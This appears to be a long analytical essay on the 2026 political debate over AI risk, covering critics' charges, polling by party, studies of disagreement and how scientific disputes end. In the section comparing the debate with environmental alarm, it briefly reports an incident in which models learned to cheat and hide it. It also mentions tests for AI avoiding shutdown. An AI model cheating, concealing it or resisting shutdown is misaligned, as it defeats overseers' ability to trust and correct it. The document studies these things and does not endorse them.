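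In one post Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant the question to arouse suspicion, but it does not fit the theory that the companies want regulation to protect them from competitors, because rules that bankrupted Anthropic would not help it. A critic could say that Amodei wants mild rules and has misjudged where they will lead, but that would make him naive rather than the author of a hoax.

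Trump's opponents responded with the same kind of objection. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* points to the $500 billion AI venture he announced in January 2025 and the millions he has spent on shares in companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. These are reasons to doubt his reassurances about AI, but they don't make AI more dangerous.

Three days after the posts, Karpf (2026), a critic of the industry, objected to Amodei on quite different grounds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agreed that commercial incentives could push companies into a race to the bottom, which is close to premise 1, and he was willing to suppose that Amodei's concern was genuine. But he argued that the head of the leading company, which was about to sell shares, should not set the pace for everyone. Someone who is certain that AI is dangerous can make the same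 objection.

### Cults, globalists and effective altruist money

The insult "doomer cult" has an argument behind it. People who work on AI safety often share friends, employers and funders, so agreement among twenty of them may be much weaker evidence than agreement among twenty people who formed their opinions independently. Their agreement may also reflect who chooses to work in the field. Suppose 50 of 1,000 AI researchers expect a catastrophe, and only those 50 take jobs in AI safety. Every safety researcher will then expect a catastrophe, although 95 per cent of AI researchers do not. Effective altruist money could have the same effect without corrupting anyone, if donors who fear AI fund researchers who already feared it.

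This matters for premises 2 and 4, the forecasts, because people often defend them by citing how many experts accept them. It is a good reason to give little weight to how many safety researchers agree and to ask people in other fields. The reasoning that persuaded the 50 could still be right.

Some critics liken concern about AI risk to religion, an accusation that did not begin on the right. In 2023 critics told *The Washington Post* that claims about extinction "sound closer to a religion than research", according to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to such critics. Torres has called the TESCREAL movements a secular religion.

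The objection that AI safety advocates are "woke" is weaker. In November 2025 Andreessen mocked Pope Leo XIV, apparently for being too woke, after the Pope asked AI developers to cultivate moral discernment. Andreessen later deleted the posts, according to Transformer's *Silicon Valley should put the mask back on*. Musk, who is hardly a woke activist, endorsed Amodei's call, while Gebru and Torres accuse much the same movement of racism. Even if every safety researcher were progressive, we would learn only which laws they were likely to favour.

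The charge of globalism contains a serious objection to policy. A columnist in Dossier argued in November that all the "doomers", whether they support Anthropic or oppose it, want to take power from individuals and give it to a central authority. The columnist cited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty, which would move AI chips to declared sites, monitor their use and restrict some research. The founder of another group, ControlAI, has proposed an international consortium with exclusive rights to the most advanced research.

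Such an authority could abuse its power, and anyone weighing a treaty should count that risk against it. The columnist also dismissed the danger as "nonsensical hypotheticals about sentient machine power", but none of the five premises requires a machine to be sentient. Someone could accept all five and still think the treaty is more dangerous than the machines.

Critics on the right accuse Anthropic of trying to capture regulation through strict rules that only the largest companies can afford, while safety advocates accuse it of doing so through weak ones. In the autumn of 2026, a bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress leaked. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that it would have replaced much state law with federal rules that made it very hard for the government to block a model. In reply to his critics, Amodei listed decisions that had gone against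 the company's interests, including supporting a California safety law, delaying the release of a powerful model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions substantially hurt the company's interests, though he thinks circumstances forced some of them.

The leaked bill is better evidence than anybody's motives, because readers can check what it would have done. If it shows that Anthropic wants to write its own rules, Congress should write different ones. The premises of AI risk arguments include no claim about who should draft the law.

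### Johnston's analysis of the critics

Critics had been asking who was behind AI safety researchers. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) asked the same about the critics. Using AI tools, he searched X by keyword, collected more than 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts promoting attacks on AI safety. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticizing METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and arguing that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary.

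All nine lines of attack had been around for some time, but they rose sharply after Coxon's resignation, which had drawn 173 million views by late September. Johnston found that much of the activity came from an overlapping network of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry or its political groups. These included Andreessen's investment firm and Leading the Future, which campaigns for the industry. The White House shared a Pentagon account's post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Johnston also found prolific critics with no known links to the industry, and a few on the left who dismissed the fears as hype.

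Johnston is himself an advocate who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against AI companies it considers reckless. His analysis also objects to arguments by pointing to who is behind them. He admits that well-funded groups are promoting the warnings too, and says only that the accusation applies equally to the people making it.

The timing is weaker evidence of a campaign than it looks, because critics acting alone would also have posted more after such a famous resignation. Searching for attacks tends to find the people who post most, many of whom work in politics, so the results can't show how many ordinary sceptics have ties to the industry. Johnston does show convincingly that people with money at stake helped spread these attacks, which is a reason to check their claims about who funds AI safety. At least one of the nine lines, the argument from liability law, is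 an ordinary policy argument, and its merit doesn't depend on any connection to Andreessen's firm.

### The comparison with environmental alarm

Trump's comparison of AI risk with climate change can persuade only those who already agree with him about the climate. People are warming the planet, so if "the same people" issued both warnings, they were right about climate, which would be a small reason to take their warning about AI more seriously.

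Two writers in Breakthrough Journal make a better comparison, between AI risk advocacy and the environmental movement. They have spent much of their careers separating the real risks of climate change and nuclear power from what they call that movement's "anti-technology apocalypticism". They claim no expertise in AI, but they recognize the way advocates put precise-looking numbers on vague scenarios and then demand sweeping remedies.

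Readers can use a resemblance like this to see where exaggeration is likely, and the two writers did go on to check for it. They explain the Hugging Face incident without supposing that the models had wills of their own. In their account, the models learned to cheat and cover it up because cheating that went unnoticed in training had earned rewards. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and an almost unlimited computing budget, in a poorly secured test environment with its usual safeguards switched off. The writers add that every high-profile incident so far has happened in training or testing, and that they see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in products sold with reasonable safeguards.

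This is an objection to the evidence, and it weakens premise 4. If ordinary safeguards work, people may well be able to stop a system that misbehaves. But the same explanation supports premise 3, because models that learned to cheat because nobody noticed are a clear example of training producing something its developers neither intended nor detected. The writers also call misalignment incoherent, since critics apply the word both to models that follow harmful instructions and to models that ignore harmless ones. This problem doesn't affect premise 3, which refers only to what the developers intended.

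They also think the debate focuses too much on extinction, because a nuclear war that AI helped to start would be unthinkable even if some people survived. They are right, but premise 5 does not mention extinction.

### Safety advocates against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a "MisAnthropic Statement". The signatories accused the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first", and called on the public to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported that at least 80 prominent people had initially signed. The number later passed 1,000, but the share sale still raised more than 81 billion dollars.

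Part of the case against Anthropic is easy to check. Its safety policy once committed it to pause development if its protections were inadequate, even if competitors continued, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. The physicist Max Tegmark also complained that its leaders warn the public about AI self-improvement while boasting about it to investors.

The statement is about whether to trust a company. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) observes that the statement is not a technical test of the company's models. People could therefore sign it for opposite reasons. Tegmark thinks AI might wipe out humanity. Steven Pinker, who also signed, has written that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. Another signatory, Guillaume Verdon, is a leading accelerationist, meaning he wants AI to advance as fast as possible.

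Hypocrisy is a poor reason to disbelieve a warning, since a doctor who smokes can still be right about cigarettes. For people who accept the AI risk argument, Anthropic's conduct makes it stronger. If the company that talks most about safety has weakened its own promises under competitive pressure, then the incentives in premise 1 are powerful, and people are more likely to fail in the way premise 4 predicts.

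In the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, the organizers make a charge about money that resembles the one from the right. They write that Anthropic's leaders built most of the AI safety field and are "roughly its sole funder", so researchers hesitate to criticize the company for fear of losing grants or jobs. "Sole" is hard to reconcile with Open Philanthropy's long record of grants in the same field. But if researchers do have this fear, it should make them too gentle about Anthropic, which is a reason to discount their praise of the company more than their warnings about AI.

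### The charges and the premises

| Charge | Evidence for the link | Premise it touches | What would follow if it were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descent from eugenics | Good for transhumanism, weaker for individual researchers | 5, in its longtermist form | Defend premise 5 by the harm to living people |
| Bostrom's racism | His own email, which he has repudiated | None | Rely less on his unsupported judgements |
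| Marketing | Anthropic's statements to investors | 2, and partly 3 | Discount what companies say about their own models |
| Distraction | Little in individuals, unknown in governments | None | Give present harms more time and money |
| Cult, or effective altruist money | Shared funders and employers | 2 and 4, where they rest on expert opinion | Ask experts outside the field |
| Woke or globalist | Thin for "woke"; published treaty proposals for "globalist" | None | Guard against abuse of power in any treaty |
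| Regulatory capture | Anthropic's leaked bill | None | Have someone else write the law |
| Same as climate alarm | Similar style of argument | 2 and 4, where they rest on guessed probabilities | Check each step of the scenario |
| Anthropic is reckless | The pause commitment it dropped | 1 and 4, which it supports | Trust the company less and worry more |

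## How far disagreement about AI risk follows political lines

Opinion about the danger of AI only partly follows party lines, even though critics on the left and the right both accuse AI safety advocates of serving their political enemies. People who argue about AI risk at length mostly disagree about what will happen and why. Ordinary Americans divide by party on some questions about AI and agree on others.

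### The reasons people give

*Why They Disagree*, by the business school researchers Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong, analyses 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast* released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models worked separately from summaries of each guest's remarks about AI, listing the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them. A third model compared the two lists with the source and wrote the final version. The models sorted the premises into present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values, and added unstated premises that the guest's argument needed.

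The result included 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and the rest neutral. The researchers matched every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which made 9,182 pairs, and the models judged that 82 per cent of the pairs really contradicted each other. The models then looked for the root disagreements in each pair, meaning those that did not simply follow from another disagreement:

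| Kind of premise | Average share of all premises | Average share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 29% | 40% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% |
| Present facts | 39% | 19% |
| Values | 17% | 11% |

Forecasts caused more than twice as many of the disagreements as they would have if speakers were equally likely to disagree about every kind of premise, and values caused fewer. The disagreement between Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is typical. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, but their forecasts differ. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, and expects well-behaved AIs to help contain bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks that systems able to modify themselves will develop too quickly for any such measures to keep up, and that people will not get a second chance.

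Disagreements like these concern two forecasts in the AI risk argument. Premise 2 is that AI will surpass people at work that brings power, and premise 4 is that people will fail to stop systems that seek power. Premise 5, that losing control would be a catastrophe, comes up less often.

The figures describe what guests told one interviewer, and a guest who reached many conclusions counts in many pairs. The models also had to infer the value judgements that speakers left unstated, which were 42.5 per cent of the total by the models' count. Two people checked the arguments extracted from 30 speakers, which gives some protection against wrong inferences.

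A more serious limit, which Koçak and colleagues acknowledge, is that the reasons people give may not be why they hold their views. Someone may expect regulation to fail because they distrust governments, or expect companies to cut corners because they distrust companies. Both would be expressing their politics, but the models would count what they said as a forecast.

### Eight weeks of argument

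If people disagreed about AI risk only because they misunderstood each other, a long discussion should reduce the disagreement. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to discuss the risk. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. In *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) present the project as a study of the limits of collaboration between people who disagree.

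For eight weeks the participants read, wrote to each other and talked on video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31. They gave these median estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100:

| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

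Even this small change had little to do with the discussion. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to notice AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main obstacle. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether testers would find that AI systems could operate on their own in dangerous ways, for example by avoiding shutdown. On average, participants expected the answer to close about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups.

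The two groups were much closer on the distant future. When the organizers asked about the next thousand years and included other severe harms, such as a large fall in population or very low well-being, the median estimates were 40 per cent among the worried and 30 per cent among the sceptics. Much of the dispute was therefore about speed. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived and put more trust in arguments with many steps.

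The organizers chose the 22 participants for their strong disagreement, so the results are weak evidence of how most experts would respond. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff and other effective altruists suggested the worried participants. The low convergence is also less unusual than it looks. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of scholars who had worked with an opponent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent reported no shift, and the rest said it was complicated.

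Nobody in either study appears to have argued out of party loyalty. But most voters have never spent 31 hours on the subject, and a party's position may matter more to them.

### What Americans tell pollsters

The partisan gap depends heavily on what pollsters ask. This gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of two parties' supporters who give a particular answer. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. Anderson and Bishop (2025) compared the parties' answers in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. In *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) instead asked how risky AI would be for society.

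Other pollsters asked about regulation. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) covers confidence in the government, and ScienceBlog described a spring 2026 survey on whether the government had done too little. In May, Axios published its annual poll with Harris on company reputations. Two later polls asked about how fast AI is developing and the risk of extinction. Their results appeared in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

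| Poll | Opinion | Share who hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2021 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Democrats 31%, Republicans more |
| Pew, 2023 | More concerned than excited | Republicans 59%, Democrats 46% |
| Pew, June 2025 | More concerned than excited | Republicans 50%, Democrats 51% |
| University of Wisconsin, October 2025 | AI is very or extremely risky for society | Republicans 47%, Democrats 49% |
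| Pew, February 2026 | Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI | Republicans 61%, Democrats 74% |
| Survey in ScienceBlog, spring 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | Republicans 53%, Democrats 77% |
| Axios Harris, May 2026 | My opinion of AI became more positive in the past year | Republicans 44%, Democrats 35% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | Republicans about half, Democrats about three-quarters |
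| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | High risk that AI will lead to human extinction | Republicans 24%, Democrats 40% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | Republicans 54%, Democrats 80% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | Fear for humankind because of AI | All adults 62%, about the same as in August 2025 |

These rows do not form a single trend because they come from different questions. A person can be more concerned than excited about AI because of deepfakes and still think human extinction from AI is impossible. Even similar questions can allow different answers. In February 2026, Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 63 per cent of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, and AP-NORC found 64 per cent in September. But 16 per cent of Pew's respondents chose "not sure", while almost everyone in the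 AP-NORC poll picked a speed.

Republicans were more worried than Democrats about AI in general up to 2023, when the gap was 13 points, but by June 2025 the gap had disappeared. A year later, 52 per cent of all adults were more concerned than excited about AI, the same share as in 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

In 2024, 70 per cent of Republicans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI well, compared with 54 per cent of Democrats. By February 2026, the gap had reversed, and Democrats were more doubtful than Republicans by 13 points. Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president in between, so people were probably judging the president as much as the technology.

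The parties also differ over the speed of AI and the risk of extinction. The 16-point gap on extinction is too large to be sampling error. Even if only half the sample answered that question, with about 400 supporters of each party, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly 6 points. Still, party is a poor guide to what any one person thinks. Most Democrats did not see a high risk of extinction, and if the two parties were equally large, Republicans would make up about three in eight of the partisans who did.

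The parties agree on much else. Most Republicans and most Democrats told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an important aim for the government. In an October poll, majorities of both parties wanted more regulation, opposed a new data center in their own community, and saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems. Balara (2025) reported that 8 in 10 voters, including majorities in every group, preferred careful development to a race with countries like China. Among the dangers with published party figures in the October poll, the parties differed most on economic inequality, which they had argued about long before anyone connected it with AI. Among Democrats, 66 per cent called it a high risk, compared with 36 per cent of Republicans.

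Both parties are also divided internally. Tech Brew (2025) described a growing rift between Republican populists and the party's allies in Silicon Valley, and noted that 99 senators had voted down a proposal to restrict state laws on AI. City Journal reports that the polling firm Echelon Insights sorted Americans into seven groups by their views on technology, energy and finance, and that both left and right include supporters and opponents of AI. In the October poll, 80 per cent of "MAGA" Republicans, who identify with Trump's movement, approved of how he was handling AI, compared with 49 per cent of other Republicans.

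Attitudes to AI companies have also become more partisan. In 2024, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by May 2026 it was 12 points higher. The difference for Anthropic was 1 point, although the company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If Republicans simply adopted the administration's view of each company, they should have rated Anthropic much lower than Democrats did. But many people may have had no view of Anthropic, since only 6 per cent of adults told Pew in February that they used its chatbot, compared with 44 per cent for OpenAI's.

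### Whether Trump's posts caused the split

Trump called fear of AI a hoax in September 2026, and a poll a month later found Democrats much more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction. He may have caused the difference, since experiments have found that people often follow their party's leaders, but these polls cannot establish that he did.

The parties had begun to diverge before he wrote the posts. By May, a Fox News poll had found Democrats more likely than Republicans to think the use of AI was moving too fast. In February and March, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), 45 per cent of Democrats and 38 per cent of Republicans gave AI a negative rating. The table has no earlier version of the October question about extinction, so these figures can't show whether the gap was already 16 points in August. The closest comparison is on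 regulation, where the gap was 24 points in the spring and 26 in October. The two surveys worded the question slightly differently, but a large effect of the posts on Republican support for regulation should still have been visible.

A gap between the parties can also widen because Democrats become more alarmed. In the same weeks, a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning, heads of AI companies asked for a slowdown, and Democrats called on Congress to act. Any of these could have alarmed Democrats without changing Republicans' views. The Reuters/Ipsos result does not show which explanation is right either. If Republicans are a third of adults, a 10-point fall in their fear would lower the national figure by only about 3 points, and a change that small could easily be mistaken for sampling error or be offset by rising fear among Democrats.

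Researchers could test Trump's influence by showing his posts to a random half of a sample, or by asking the same people the same question before and after one of his announcements. Until someone does, it is reasonable to suspect that he changed some of his supporters' views, but there is no sound basis for estimating how many.

### Opinion in other countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with a median of 34 per cent across 25 countries. Older people, women and people with less education were particularly likely to be concerned.

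The political differences that IT-Online describes in Pew's international results are about whom people trust to regulate AI. People on the right had more confidence in the United States, as did Europeans who support right-wing populist parties. Supporters of populist parties had less confidence in the European Union. Similarly, 54 per cent of American Democrats but only a third of Republicans trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively.

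In Canada, *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compared 1,100 local politicians with 5,510 of their constituents and found systematic differences in how the two groups expected AI to affect firms, consumers and workers. Voters and their representatives can apparently disagree about AI for reasons other than party. None of this research included questions about AI escaping human control, so it cannot show whether that fear divides left from right outside the United States.

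### How a new issue becomes partisan

When a subject is new, voters and politicians do not yet know which side they are supposed to take. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied American state legislatures at that stage, between 2019 and 2022. They identify four choices that can trigger party loyalties:

1. How supporters define the problem. A new problem, such as software that nobody can inspect, divides legislators less than an old one, such as racial discrimination.
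2. Which policy they propose. Requiring companies to notify people is less divisive than formal regulation.
3. Who speaks for it. Academics are acceptable to both parties on some questions, while civil rights groups and business lobbies bring their usual opponents with them.
4. Which area of policy it falls under. A bill about policing inherits old quarrels about policing.

In a survey that began in December 2021, 129 legislators from 44 states answered questions about AI. About 65 per cent thought it better to start regulating now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties differed on how to regulate, with 67 per cent of the Democrats but 38 per cent of the Republicans preferring formal government regulation to lighter oversight. Only about 2 per cent of those invited took part, so these percentages are rough.

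The researchers also did case studies of four state AI laws. One, passed in Idaho in 2019, dealt with software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Republicans dominated the legislature, and a Republican, Representative Chaney, sponsored the bill. It originally required proof that the software was free of bias, and supporters warned that the software could discriminate by race. Another representative denied this. A spokesman for defence lawyers said that the existing bail system was unfair to people without money, and that the bill was delaying reform over a theoretical problem.

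Chaney and his allies then talked less about race and more about how nobody could see the weight the software gave each factor. The American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over algorithms that Idaho had used for Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. That made the bill seem less about crime and more about how government should use computers. Chaney dropped the requirement to prove that the software was free of bias but kept the public's right to inspect it, and the amended bill passed unanimously.

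The bill also had a powerful business backer, Jeff Clayton, who represents companies that insure bail bonds and helped to draft it. Those companies lose money when courts release people without bail, which the software would have encouraged. This commercial motive made regulation easier for Republicans to support, and it did not weaken the case for letting the public inspect the software.

In Colorado, a 2021 bill on insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. Insurers were on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other, and no academics testified. A year later, the same legislature passed a bill restricting facial recognition with some Republican support, after six academics had backed it. The contrast is consistent with the theory that academic involvement reduces party conflict, but the bills differed in so many ways that nobody can say how much the academics contributed.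 The study also covered only bills that passed, so it missed any that party conflict blocked.

None of these bills concerned an AI system escaping control. If the same triggers apply, the parties should agree fairly easily on that danger, because it is new and neither party is identified with it. Agreeing on remedies should be harder, since a treaty or a licensing system raises old arguments about the size of government and national independence. A May poll by Fox News (2026) fits this expectation. Asked about priorities for regulating AI, 83 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans put protecting the public interest first. But 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries, while 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act alone.

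In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues looked for economic beliefs among voters that could lead to partisan conflict. They asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, then grouped them using latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people by their pattern of answers instead of by age or party. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes the result as four types of belief, ranging from strong support to a sense of threat.

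A significant part of the public expected AI to harm consumers and to replace workers rather than make them more productive. These people preferred policies that delay job losses, such as restrictions on automation, over policies that help workers adapt. These beliefs already followed party lines to some extent, and Borwein and colleagues concluded that politicians could easily exploit the division.

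That conclusion is a prediction, and other work by members of the team gives a reason for caution. They asked about 6,000 Americans and Canadians what governments should do about jobs lost to AI. Retraining was by far the most popular answer and had support across party lines, Northeastern Global News reports. Voters can disagree about who will lose from AI and still want the same remedy, though that agreement may last only until party leaders call for different ones.

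### Whether partisan allies damage the cause

People who want governments to act on AI risk disagree about whether to welcome help from famous partisans. The journalist Garrison Lovely thinks they should, in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (2026). He agrees that it would be bad if the right became more hostile to AI safety, but denies that support from the left has this effect once an issue is both prominent and popular. He thinks a politician benefits from taking up a popular cause without harming it.

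Lovely's main evidence is that Trump, under fierce partisan criticism, retreated on tariffs and on the federal operation in Minneapolis because the policies were unpopular. Lovely also recalls that when Senator Bernie Sanders publicly opposed Flock cameras, which record passing cars, many people on the right said they disliked Sanders but agreed with him. Trump may be the only person who can halt the development of the most advanced AI, and Lovely expects him to act only if the issue becomes much more prominent. Lovely would recruit partisans on both sides because they have many of the largest audiences, and he wants donors to fund right-wing groups as well.

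The opposing case starts from evidence on how issues become partisan. Jacobson and colleagues found that advocates whom legislators associate with one party can provoke the other. Koçak and colleagues worry that disagreements over forecasts and causes, which evidence could still narrow, will turn into conflicts over identity and values. *Artificial Debates* warns that an opportunistic political force could build a professional and radical movement on public anger about AI. Advocates of careful regulation might then end up allied with a campaign for something else.

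The two sides disagree partly because they measure success differently. Lovely's examples are about whether a president changes course, while his opponents' evidence is mostly about what voters and legislators think. A cause can also lose majority support in one party without becoming less popular overall. In October, 80 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans wanted more regulation, an average of 67 per cent if the parties are equally large. If a campaign led by Democrats changed those figures to 88 and 46, the average would still be 67, but most Republicans would no longer want more regulation, and a Republican senator would have less reason to vote for it.

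In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, as Reason described in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. A month later, 54 per cent of Republicans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, about as many as in the spring. This counts against the fear that his support for regulation would quickly turn Republicans against it. The figure does not show what Republicans thought of his bill, which went much further than most regulation, or how many had heard of it.

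Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's chief strategist, signed a public statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe and the public supports it. His involvement does not seem to have driven Democrats away, since 80 per cent of them wanted more regulation a year later. Nor does he seem to have turned Trump's movement against Trump's policy, since 80 per cent of MAGA Republicans approved of that policy. But they may approve of almost anything Trump does, and the figure might have been higher without Bannon.

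The 2026 midterm elections are a poor test, because people vote on many issues at once and much of the campaign debate about AI was about data centers. If Lovely's theory is right, Democrats should have gained from opposing an unpopular policy, and there was a small sign of this before the vote. In April, Americans were about evenly split over which party they trusted more on AI, but in October they preferred the Democrats by 26 per cent to 19. About half trusted neither, so neither party had won broad trust on the issue. In the same poll, 58 per cent of Republicans opposed a data center in their own community despite Trump's strong support for building them, so his view evidently influences them less when the site is nearby.

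The strongest evidence for Lovely's view is Trump's announcement in November that the United States and China agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" for AI. He made it after talks with President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). He had called the danger a hoax two months earlier, and criticism from Democrats did not stop him from discussing limits with a rival power.

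The criticism may not have caused it either. The two governments had already agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI, and Trump could have wanted an agreement with China for trade or security reasons. He had met technology executives that month and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, so he may have been looking for guardrails that put little burden on the companies. In any case, talk of guardrails without details falls far short of the freeze on development that Lovely hopes for.

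Pollsters could use the announcement to measure Trump's influence on his own party. In May, 6 in 10 Republicans wanted the United States to regulate AI without coordinating with other countries. If the same question now found many Republicans in favour of coordination, while Democrats' views had hardly changed, that would suggest Trump's supporters follow him towards AI safety as readily as they follow him away from it.

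## How scientific disputes end, and whether they subside

Closure, the end of a scientific dispute, can come through evidence, authority, compromise or loss of interest. If Trump's supporters did follow him towards AI safety, the political quarrel would grow quieter, but nobody would have learned whether AI systems can escape human control.

### Resolution, force and abandonment

In 1987 the philosophers Engelhardt and Caplan edited *Scientific Controversies*, a collection of essays on how scientific disputes end. In it, the philosopher Ernan McMullin distinguished three endings. One is resolution, in which the participants come to agree because of evidence and argument. For example, geologists argued for about fifty years over whether continents move. Most opponents of the idea accepted it in the 1960s, when surveys found matching magnetic stripes in the seabed on either side of mid-ocean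 ridges.

McMullin used "closure" only when something other than evidence, such as a government or a court, ends a dispute. "Forced closure" is a clearer name, since most writers use "closure" for every kind of ending. The Soviet ban on genetics in 1948 is an extreme case. The remaining kind is abandonment, in which people lose interest or die before the question is settled. Leibniz complained that Newton had named no cause by which the sun could pull on a planet across empty space. Physicists in the next century mostly stopped asking for a cause, because Newton's law gave the right predictions without one.

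Public disputes often end in a mix of these ways. The 1987 volume examines four such disputes, including one over Laetrile, a supposed cancer drug made from apricot kernels. More than twenty American states had legalized Laetrile by the time doctors published a trial on 178 patients in 1982. The drug did not shrink their tumours, and some patients had dangerous levels of cyanide in their blood. The trial resolved the dispute for nearly all cancer specialists, although some clinics went on selling the drug.

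Another of the four disputes was whether homosexuality is a disease. The board of the American Psychiatric Association removed it from the list of mental disorders in 1973, and 58 per cent of the members who voted the next year upheld the decision. Critics scoffed at settling a medical question by ballot, though there was also evidence. In the 1950s the psychologist Evelyn Hooker had given personality tests to 30 gay and 30 straight men, and experts could not tell from the results which men were gay. But no test can show whether a harmless difference counts as a disease. That depends on what the word means, which somebody had to decide, by a vote or in some other way.

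The essays also cover workplace safety standards and nuclear power. Nearly forty years later, people are still arguing about nuclear power.

### Specialists, other disciplines and the public

A dispute can end among the people who study a question while it continues in neighbouring disciplines or among the public. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, based on a study of twelve children. Four years later, Danish researchers compared more than 500,000 children and found no more autism among the vaccinated. Specialists considered the question settled. But in November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, under a health secretary who had long promoted the link, changed its website to say that studies had not ruled out a link.

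Outsiders often can't tell that specialists have stopped arguing, because each side in a public controversy finds its own experts. The sociologist Brian Martin observes that such controversies increasingly feature experts disagreeing in public. A television debate with one guest on each side looks the same whether specialists are split evenly or a hundred to one.

### Dating agreement from citations

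Shwed and Bearman (2010), in *The Temporal Structure of Scientific Consensus Formation*, devised a way to measure agreement among specialists without judging the science. They treated the papers on a question as a network linked by citations. When researchers are divided, they mostly cite their own camp, so the network splits into clusters. As they come to agree, the clusters become less distinct.

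The measure of clustering is called modularity:

modularity = share of citations within groups − share expected by chance

Suppose two camps of equal size make 100 citations in total. If authors ignored the camps, about 50 would stay within a camp. If 90 stay within a camp instead, modularity is 0.90 − 0.50, or 0.40. If the camps then dissolve and only 55 stay within a camp, modularity falls to 0.05. A computer searches for the grouping of papers that gives the highest modularity, so researchers don't need to know which paper belongs to which side.

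Shwed and Bearman first tried the method on conclusions that scientists now regard as settled, such as that smoking causes cancer and that coffee does not. They found that disputes approach agreement along different paths, which they summarized in *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, a later reply to critics. Research on smoking in the 1950s was cyclical, with scientists returning repeatedly to the same question. Climate research followed a spiral, in which scientists answered one question and then argued about new ones. The literature on autism and vaccines was flat, because researchers disagreed little among themselves and were answering critics outside the field.

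The climate result helps explain why people often think scientists still doubt that humans are warming the planet. Scientists have answered that question, and answering it led to new ones, for example about clouds and ice sheets. A visitor to a climate conference would hear plenty of disagreement about these newer questions and might mistake it for doubt about human-caused warming.

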